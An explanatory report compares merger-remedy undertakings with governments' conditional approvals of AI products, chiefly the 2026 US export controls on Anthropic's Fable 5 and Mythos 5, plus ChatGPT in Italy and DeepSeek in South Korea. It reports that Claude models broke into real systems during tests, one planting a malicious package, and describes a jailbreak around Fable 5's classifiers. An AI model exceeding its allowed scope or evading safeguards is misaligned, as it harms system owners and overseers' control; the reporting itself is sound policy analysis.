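# Trading market access for AI safety commitments, and whether conditional approvals hold

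## What conditional approval means, and why merger review is the comparison

A conditional approval is permission to sell, release, export or merge that a government gives a company in exchange for stated promises about the company's later behaviour. The government controls something the company wants, such as access to a national market or foreign customers, or the right to buy a rival. Lawyers call the company's promise an undertaking.

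For decades, competition authorities have approved mergers on the condition that the companies keep certain promises. Governments have only recently begun to make similar deals with AI companies, whose promises concern safety and security, such as letting officials test a product before release or warning them when someone finds a way around its safeguards. The best-known case involves frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Nobody knows yet how well AI companies will keep such promises once they have approval, and the merger record is the best place to look for clues.

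### Three forms of the bargain

Governments trade market access for commitments in three ways. These look similar at first, but differ in what happens when a company breaks its commitments.

The simplest form of conditional approval is a licence with conditions. The company may not act until the government approves, and the approval comes with terms. An export licence can work this way. It is government permission to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. Under US rules, a company can "export" technology without anything leaving the building, by giving a foreign colleague access to it, which officials call a deemed export.

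EU merger control is also a licensing system. According to the *Commission notice on remedies acceptable under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008), the European Commission cannot write its own conditions into an approval. The companies have to offer commitments, and if these fall short, the Commission has to prohibit the merger. If a company never sells a business that it promised to sell, the clearance stops applying. If it skips a step towards the sale, such as appointing a trustee to handle it, the Commission may revoke the clearance and may also fine the company.

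A government can also lift a restriction it has already imposed. In June 2026, the US withdrew export controls on two Anthropic models after the company agreed to a list of security duties, according to the German broadcaster DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. Once the restriction is lifted, the company no longer needs permission, so the government has no licence to revoke. Its main threat is reimposition, which means bringing the restriction back because the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. That requires a new decision, and by then customers may depend on the product.

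US agencies "do not affirmatively approve proposed mergers", according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. Instead, they let a waiting period run out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that review mergers, can stop a merger only by suing, as its chairman, Andrew Ferguson (2025), explained in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*. So a company that gives undertakings gets a decision not to object in return. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) makes a similar trade early in its reviews, when it can accept undertakings instead of opening an in-depth investigation.

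When an authority decides not to object to a merger, it has no licence to revoke and no ban to restore, so the companies' promise needs legal force of its own. In the US, that force usually comes from a consent decree. The Department of Justice's *Merger Remedies Manual* (2020), which the department withdrew in 2022 but which still explains the mechanics well, defines a consent decree as an agreement that the department and the companies file publicly in federal court and that becomes a binding court order once the court enters it. If a company then breaks the agreement, the judge can punish it for contempt. The FTC issues its own orders, which have a similar effect.

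### Selling a business and promising to behave

Merger authorities call the fix for a problematic merger a remedy, and they sort remedies into two kinds. A structural remedy changes who owns what, usually through the sale of a business. When Synopsys, which makes chip design software, agreed to buy the software company Ansys for $35 billion, the FTC allowed the deal on condition that the two sell off the products where they competed. Mondaq's *FTC Allows $35 Billion Merger To Go Through With A Divestiture* lists Synopsys's optical and photonic software tools and an Ansys tool that measures how much power a chip design will use, all sold to Keysight Technologies. Keysight then competes with the merged company because it wants the customers, so no official has to keep checking that it does.

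A behavioural remedy governs how the merged company acts after the merger. Vodafone and Three, two British mobile networks, merged after promising to invest £11 billion in their network over eight years and to cap some prices for three years, as Baker McKenzie's *Antitrust Authorities Open Path for More Merger Remedies* (2026) recounts. Somebody has to keep checking that the company makes the investment and respects the price caps.

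The two halves of the Vodafone promise work differently, though. The CMA's *Merger remedies* (2025), its guidance for merging companies, separates "enabling" remedies, which stimulate competition or remove obstacles to it, from "controlling" remedies, which directly limit a bad outcome. The price caps are controlling, and the CMA wanted them as a stopgap while the investment took effect. The investment is enabling, on the reasoning that a company with a lot of new network capacity has a strong incentive to fill it by making customers better offers. If that works, the promise changes the company's incentives, and the authority can eventually stop monitoring it.

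AI safety promises are nearly all behavioural, because an AI company has no division it could sell to make its model safe. The CMA counts outright prohibition as a structural remedy, so the nearest AI equivalent of a structural remedy is probably to keep the ban.

Most of these promises also look more like a price cap than a network investment. A stricter safeguard blocks more harmless requests along with the harmful ones, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes about the company's own safeguards. That annoys paying customers. The company has other reasons to keep safeguards strong, such as its reputation, but as long as the promise lasts, it will face some commercial pressure to loosen them.

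This leaves AI regulators relying on the kind of remedy that merger authorities like least. The European Commission accepts promises about future behaviour "only exceptionally". Ferguson has warned that they can lock the FTC into "the status of a monitor for individual firms" (quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). JD Supra's *Back On Track* counts ten US merger settlements in 2025, of which seven were purely structural, two were mixed and only one was purely behavioural. The CMA is somewhat more open to behavioural remedies and now accepts that they can work in some cases, though it still thinks a structural remedy is more likely to solve the problem.

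Where authorities do accept a promise about conduct, they usually want a monitoring trustee. This is an outside person or firm, often an accounting firm or a consultancy, that reports to the authority on whether the company is complying. Because the company pays the trustee, the CMA protects the trustee's independence by approving the choice of firm, its instructions and its pay. The trustee may not take orders from the company, and typically only the CMA can end the appointment early. The European Commission calls the trustee its "eyes and ears" and describes promises that nobody can effectively monitor as "mere declarations of intention".

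### Why mergers are the best comparison available

Negotiations over mergers and AI safety have a similar structure, though their subjects have little in common.

One company, or a merging pair, negotiates with one authority. The company knows far more about its own business than the officials do; the European Commission says that "only the parties have all the relevant information" needed to judge whether a remedy will work. Both sides also face time pressure. Merging companies want to close their deal, and officials have to decide before a waiting period ends or a court date arrives. A company can take advantage of the deadline by making its offer late. McDermott's *US M&A activity* notes that late proposals leave the FTC less time to test them. An AI company with a suspended product is in a similar hurry, since it loses money and customers every week the product is off the market.

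Merger review most closely resembles trading market access for AI safety commitments in its timing. Companies offer commitments to get clearance, and they normally carry them out after they have it. Before the decision, the authority can hold up a deal worth billions. Once it approves the merger, it loses that leverage and has to rely on the commitments it got in writing.

Merger authorities partly address this by getting as much as possible done before they approve a deal. They may require the companies to find a buyer for the unwanted business, or even sign the sale agreement, before clearance. Skadden's *Beyond Divestitures* (2026) finds such arrangements in more than half of the remedy cases before the European Commission and the CMA since January 2024. This works for selling a business but much less well for conduct, because nobody can carry out next year's behaviour in advance. An AI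 company can install a new safeguard, and the government can test it, before a ban is lifted, but the company can't report weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

Mergers also offer a long public record. Between December 2018 and October 2025, Britain's CMA alone cleared 40 deals on undertakings at the early stage and another 13 with remedies after in-depth investigations, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CMA Consultation on New Merger Remedies Guidance* (2025). Authorities have also examined the results of many older remedies.

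Foreign investment review is closer in subject than merger review. When a foreign investor buys into a sensitive American business, the US government may demand a mitigation agreement, a contract in which the company accepts security conditions so that the government will allow the investment. But the terms are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether the promises held. Outsiders also need published terms before they can look for a side deal, which is a promise or benefit that was part of the bargain but left out of those terms.

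### Where AI safety differs

The comparison is weak in at least three ways, and the most basic is measurement. The CMA worries about what it calls specification risk, the risk that nobody can describe the required conduct clearly enough to tell compliance from breach. Its example is a promise to supply rivals on "fair and reasonable" terms, which may be too vague to enforce. A price cap is easier to check because a customer can compare the bill with the cap.

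Safety has no such number yet. Suppose a company promises to fix every serious jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, within a week. A researcher then uses a jailbreak to make the company's model find a software flaw that several weaker models can also find. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that jailbreak is serious. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to describe a jailbreak's severity and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

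The problem may be fixable. Software security has a common scale for rating flaws, and Anthropic has drafted one for jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find. But the scale is an early draft, and Anthropic is leading the work even though the scale would grade its own products.

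The CMA also considers behavioural remedies less risky in mature, stable industries, and where a product will change, it wants the terms to provide for that explicitly. Vodafone's promise runs for eight years, and the company will still be running a phone network when it ends. AI companies replace their models within months. When Anthropic compared Fable 5 with older systems in June 2026, the list included three versions of one earlier model, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. A promise about one named model may mean little once customers have moved to its successor. Extending the promise to all future models means covering products that nobody has built.

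The standard for judging severity also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would rate as severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. A company could therefore be in breach one year and compliant a few years later without changing anything.

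The remaining difference is who notices a breach. If a merged company overcharges, its customers see the price on their bills and can complain. The CMA counts on customers, rivals and suppliers to report some violations, though it doesn't expect too much of them because they may lack information or fear reprisals. In Britain, anyone who loses money because a company broke its undertakings can also sue the company.

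A broken safety promise may have no such witness. Someone who jailbreaks a model has got what they wanted, so they have no reason to report it. A hospital that loses its files to ransomware can rarely tell whether an AI model helped write the code, let alone which one. Researchers at Amazon, not a victim, found the bypass that led to the American controls of June 2026.

Officials can check some AI commitments more directly than merger commitments, because they can attack a model's safeguards themselves at any time. A merger authority can't run an experiment to see whether a merged company would raise prices. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked Fable 5's safeguards in this way. But such attacks only test promises about how the model behaves. If a company promises to tell the government promptly about misuse, most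 of the evidence of a breach will be in the company's own records.

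## The American bargain over Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced two new AI models off the market, then lifted its restrictions eighteen days later in return for promises. The models came from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude. The two sides bargained in private, so outsiders know the terms mainly from Anthropic's posts and from letters that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to the company, which reporters and lawyers have quoted.

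### An order that disclaimed licensing

Ten days before the crackdown, the government promised a voluntary system. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how capable AI models are at hacking and cyber defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

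In the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

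That disclaimer only stops officials from reading a licensing power into the order itself. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department relied on export control law when it acted against Anthropic. A further clause bars anyone from using the order to claim enforceable rights against the government, so a company couldn't win in court by relying on the disclaimer alone.

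### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the main model when a request looks like hacking.

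Anthropic had told officials Fable 5's release date several times and they had not objected, a source close to the company told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and only in the second did the government approve the release rather than just not object to it.

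The trouble began at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak while stress-testing Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

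Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later played down Amazon's part. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He also said the department had not asked other agencies to review the decision and did not have to.

Anthropic and the government give different accounts of Friday 12 June. Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Officials say they had already tried for hours to persuade the company to act. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the flaw or to pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware. A senior White House official told Politico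 that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

These accounts may be compatible. Anthropic's side says its executives told officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same thing. Officials who believed they had an emergency may well have taken that as a refusal.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, points out that he did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which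 confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence. It became public when Bloomberg printed it four days later.

The order allowed American citizens to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the ban included deemed exports to foreigners living in the US. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect at once. By about 10 p.m., the company had switched off both models for all users.

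This gave the government much more bargaining power than the letter alone suggests. A company that could screen its users by nationality might have kept its American business running while it negotiated, but Anthropic had no sales of either model until it reached a deal.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic objected the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and said the flaws found this way were minor and already known. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak like this justified a recall, the same standard would stop every frontier developer from releasing anything.

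Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested the claim that other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

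Anthropic also had an explanation for how the technique got through. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than ever before. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers should therefore reach only routine work, and Anthropic put Amazon's finding in that category. It contrasts such cases with a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had yet found one for Fable 5.

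Anthropic had a large financial stake in its judgment of its own product, but outside experts largely agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions software defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

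The government's case depended less on what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 than on what else the model could do. Sacks described the safeguards as the barrier between a consumer product and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell below the level set by Mythos. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, because fully jailbreaking it would not give someone abilities close to those of Mythos, as fully jailbreaking Fable 5 would.

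That is a reasonable worry, and Anthropic itself had said that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. But one narrow bypass is weak evidence that a universal one is near. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

Officials also had grievances that testing the jailbreak could not resolve. One official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response and said the experience had damaged trust, Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

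Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. These included a South Korean telecoms firm that officials thought might be linked to China. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked, according to a source on Anthropic's side. Even so, the NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when the two sides discussed Fable (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

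If the list was a large part of the real complaint, a promise to consult the government about who gets access would have come closer to resolving it than a better classifier would have.

### The talks and the first clearance

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The next day they met officials at the Commerce Department, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined them. Lutnick was also holding regular calls with the company.

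According to press accounts, officials first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic doubted that any developer could build them, and many security experts agreed. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. On Thursday 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a more modest deal under which Anthropic would get its models back and help the government develop a way to judge how dangerous a future jailbreak was. By then, members of Congress had begun writing to Lutnick with questions, including in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

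So the demand moved from a guaranteed result to a process. That probably made agreement possible, since Anthropic couldn't honestly have promised a model that nobody would ever jailbreak. It also made the bargain vaguer. Axios's *They screwed us* (2026) had quoted a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said that if perfect safeguards proved impossible, the solution might be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". It would be hard to tell when a company had broken a promise to change its attitude.

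The first clearance came on Friday 26 June, when Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex to the letter. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model.

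Axios quoted more of the letter in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but did not elaborate. He reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list of organisations "at any time". Critics called the administration's choice of trusted companies unfair and opaque, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

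The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This order makes some sense because the government could decide who used Mythos 5, and an approved hospital or bank is unlikely to use it for an attack. Fable 5 was meant for the general public, so its safety depended much more on the safeguards that officials had stopped trusting.

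### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On the same Friday, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, released its newest model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do, and it limited the release at the government's request, though no export control letter required it to. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and the best route to wider availability "in the coming weeks". According to Axios, OpenAI also complained that such government reviews were not sustainable.

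By mid-July, GPT-5.6 was putting pressure on Anthropic in the consumer market. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, wrote that competition from a version called GPT-5.6 Sol made Anthropic keep Fable 5 in some subscription plans. OpenAI therefore seems to have expanded access to GPT-5.6 from a government-approved list to ordinary customers in about three weeks.

OpenAI's staged release looks a lot like the one the June executive order describes, with early access for the government and then for a group of trusted partners. The arrangement was formally voluntary, as the order says, but OpenAI was deciding whether to agree two weeks after the government had shut down its rival's best models. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's path.

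OpenAI accepted a delay before its launch, while Anthropic lost a product that customers were already using. Other developers would have good reason to prefer OpenAI's position, whatever they thought of the government's legal powers. The courts never tested those powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued over the June order but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane.

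### What Anthropic promised on 30 June

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on Tuesday 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) sets out the three undertakings identified in Lutnick's letter to Brown. Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments that day, which only partly matches the one in the letter.

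| Undertaking in Lutnick's letter, as Spencer Fane reports it | Closest commitments in Anthropic's post |
|---|---|
| Proactively detect and address security risks | Monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock; begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe class |
| Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future model releases | Give officials early access to certain models and their safeguards; help develop a voluntary industry standard |
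| Inform the government of malicious activity | Quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse; share threat reports before publishing them |

Anthropic's versions are more specific, but they still leave the company a lot of discretion. It promises early access only for models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, without saying who decides which models qualify. It promises to notify officials "quickly" but sets no deadline.

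The post also contains offers that don't correspond to any of the three undertakings. Anthropic said it would set up teams to work on government priorities and provide significant computing power for government testing and research. It described its whole list as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company would be in breach if it cut back the computing power next year.

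At the end of the letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider and to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's lawyers, who had represented Legion in its suit and so were not neutral, point out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposition and doesn't provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. They add that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed.

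The phrase about circumstances is the more troubling half for Anthropic. The company could keep every promise and still lose the licence exemption because a rival country had stolen something, or because officials had changed their minds about the risk. It would still have a strong reason to keep the government happy, but that is not quite the same as keeping the written promises, and other people can check only whether it keeps the promises.

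Anthropic had also worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through in the rest isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

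The figure measures how well Anthropic closed one known hole, not how hard it would be to find another. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts the figure is based on. If, as Anthropic argued, the hole had led only to harmless work, closing it may have done more to restore trust than to reduce danger.

Researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the safeguards, and their view is better evidence because they work for the department that imposed the ban and had no stake in Fable 5's sales. Anthropic reports that they tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". But the wording is Anthropic's and seems to cover the old safeguards as well. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is harder to see why Commerce needed to shut the model down.

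### What has happened since

The controls have not visibly returned. Anthropic has since put newer versions, including *Claude Fable 5.2*, on general sale to individuals and businesses. So whatever Commerce thinks of the company's conduct, it has not ordered another shutdown like the one in June. Milder responses would be much harder to see. The June order began as a confidential notice to one company, and officials could raise a complaint the same way or by phone.

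The first serious test of the undertakings came within weeks. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, explains that the models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them a real internet connection. In one case, Mythos 5 put a malicious software package in a public repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real.

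Whether the June undertakings covered these incidents is a matter of interpretation. The promise to detect and address security risks seems the closest fit. A test environment with an accidental route to the internet is a security risk in the ordinary sense, and Mythos 5 was one of the two models in Lutnick's letters. But the promise came out of a dispute about outsiders getting past the safeguards on a released product, so Anthropic could argue that it doesn't cover mistakes in testing.

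The promise to report malicious activity is even less clear. It most naturally refers to people misusing a model, and nobody in these tests had asked for an attack on a real company. But the owner of a hacked system would probably call the intrusion malicious whoever or whatever was behind it. If the full terms define "malicious activity", it may be obvious to Anthropic and Commerce whether the promise covers these intrusions.

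Anthropic's public disclosure counts in its favour, since a company determined to hide breaches would not have published an account of them. But it doesn't establish compliance, because the undertaking is to inform the government, and readers can't tell from the date of a blog post when officials heard, or whether they heard from Anthropic first.

Other parts of the bargain leave even less public evidence. Pre-release testing happens in private, and the government has not published the framework that the executive order called for by August. Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation at the July hearing, but that was two weeks after the deal and before the first disclosure. The classifier is easier to examine from outside because anyone with an account can try to get past it. But Anthropic has said it will keep adjusting the classifier to reduce false alarms, and none of the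 three undertakings, as Spencer Fane reports them, sets 99% as a minimum.

Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its planned public share sale that government actions and attitudes towards the company could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In the public filing in late October, it also warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

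Those warnings help show why the threat of reimposition carries weight. They are poor evidence about compliance, because a company has to warn investors about a hostile government whether or not it is keeping its promises. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much as possible like a normal company. This may matter more for the bargain than the warnings do. Strict safeguards that turn away legitimate work are one such sacrifice, and once the shares are trading, Anthropic will have to justify them to investors as well as customers.

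## Other AI products allowed back or approved on conditions

Governments had struck similar bargains with AI companies before June 2026, mostly over privacy and sexual images rather than hacking. In Italy, South Korea and three South-East Asian countries, a chatbot became partly or wholly unavailable, then returned after its maker promised changes. Two American states also got promises from OpenAI before letting it restructure. These deals are older than Anthropic's, so there has been more time to see whether the promises held, and the Italian authority recorded in detail which ones did not.

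### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry into the bug and also objected that OpenAI had not properly told people it was training models on their data, had no clear legal basis for the training, and did not check users' ages. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off there.

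Twelve days later, the Garante set nine conditions for allowing the service back, most of them due by 30 April. The table merges overlapping conditions and draws on Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the authority later judged the results.

| What the Garante required | Deadline (2023) | What OpenAI reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it trains models on personal data, and show users the notice before they register | 30 April | Published a notice and linked it from the log-in and registration pages |
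| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Cited "legitimate interest" instead |
| Let people object to the use of their data, including people who don't use ChatGPT | 30 April | Added online forms |
| Let people correct false statements about themselves, or delete the data if correction is impossible | 30 April | Offered deletion; was still researching correction |
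| Screen out users who say they are under 18 | 30 April | Blocked under-13s; admitted older teenagers who confirmed a parent's consent |
| Submit a plan for real age checks, to start by 30 September | 31 May | Listed options in May; chose an outside firm in September |
| Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed in advance | 15 May | Ran newspaper items without prior agreement |

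OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met every requirement due that month, and ChatGPT came back the same day. The claim was not quite true, because OpenAI could not yet correct false statements and its age screen was looser than the order required. But officials could check most of the required measures by opening the website and trying to register. The Garante later counted the age screen and the new privacy notice in OpenAI's favour.

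OpenAI had more trouble with the two conditions that fell due after the return, a public campaign and age checks. The campaign consisted of a newspaper interview with its technology chief, Mira Murati, paid notices in two newspapers, a page on its own site and a proposal to make a video with the Garante. The Garante objected within three days because OpenAI had not agreed the content with it. OpenAI then offered television and radio messages, which the Garante said fell below expectations. In September, OpenAI told the Garante that it planned to check ages using Yoti, a company that can estimate a person's age from a selfie with an average error of about 1.8 years.

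In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Most of the fine was for conduct before the ban, but €5.68 million was for failing to run the campaign properly. The Garante treated this as a serious breach because the campaign was one of the conditions for bringing ChatGPT back. It rejected the excuse that OpenAI had been a small organisation with little time, and ordered a new six-month campaign.

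OpenAI never had to run it, because the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds. Under EU data protection law, a company with a base in one member state answers mainly to that state's authority for its cross-border activities. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then. The judge ruled that if a company establishes a base in another member state before the final decision, the case passes to that state's authority.

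PPC Land (2026) points out that the court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken its conditions. In principle, that question is now for Ireland to decide. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante's decision had been the fullest public account of how an AI company carried out its side of such a bargain, and the authority had removed it from its website after the court suspended the fine in 2025.

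The Garante had reserved the right to intervene again, urgently if necessary, if OpenAI carried out the conditions badly, but it never blocked ChatGPT a second time. Shutting out 1.8 million monthly users over a weak advertising campaign would have looked absurd, so the authority's remaining option was a fine, which took almost eighteen months to impose and failed for reasons unrelated to the breach. The authority that accepts a promise may also lack the power to enforce it later, and a company can influence which authority has that power by choosing where to set up.

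### South Korea and DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot in South Korea on 15 January 2025, with a privacy policy only in Chinese and English. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to ask what happened to users' data, and DeepSeek soon admitted that it had not taken Korean law into account. On 15 February, it withdrew the app from Korean app stores on the commission's recommendation. This stopped new downloads, but people who already had the app could keep using it, Fortune (2025) reported.

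The commission found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the US without telling the users or getting their consent. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported that 1.5 million people may have been affected. One recipient, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance, got the full text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said the transfers helped with security and app design, but the commission saw no reason to send whole prompts for that.

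DeepSeek made many of its fixes while the inspection was still running. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), it added an option to keep prompts out of training on 17 March, revised its privacy policy on 28 March and stopped the prompt transfers on 10 April. It also added age checks and repaired several security flaws. On 24 April, the commission recommended further steps, including finding a legal basis for sending data abroad and deleting the prompts already sent.

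Under Korean law, a corrective recommendation isn't binding at first, but if the company accepts it within ten days, it has the force of a legal order. The company then has 60 days to report what it has done. The regulator therefore gets an enforceable promise without going to court, which an American agency would have to do to get a consent decree.

The commission let DeepSeek decide when to return, according to Asia Business Daily, and downloads resumed on 28 April. *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025) reports that the company had formally accepted the recommendations, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it accepted them only partially. Both may be right, because the commission had also issued separate, purely advisory recommendations, such as deleting data collected from children.

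Officials promised at least two follow-up reviews, but there is very little public record of them. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, when the commission issued a finding during the final review of a competition for good administrative practice. That suggests officials were pleased with how they had handled the case, but it gives little information about what DeepSeek did after April. The deletion of old prompts is the hardest part to verify. Anyone in Seoul can check the app for the training opt-out, but without access to the company's systems, they have to trust that a company in Beijing has erased its copies.

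Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, give a "qualified yes" on whether DeepSeek responded adequately in South Korea. They contrast this with Europe, where DeepSeek responded to questions from Italy's Garante in January 2025 by saying that EU law did not apply to it. The Garante banned it within two days. A year later, the ban was still in force, and DeepSeek's European version still lacked the training opt-out the company had built for Koreans.

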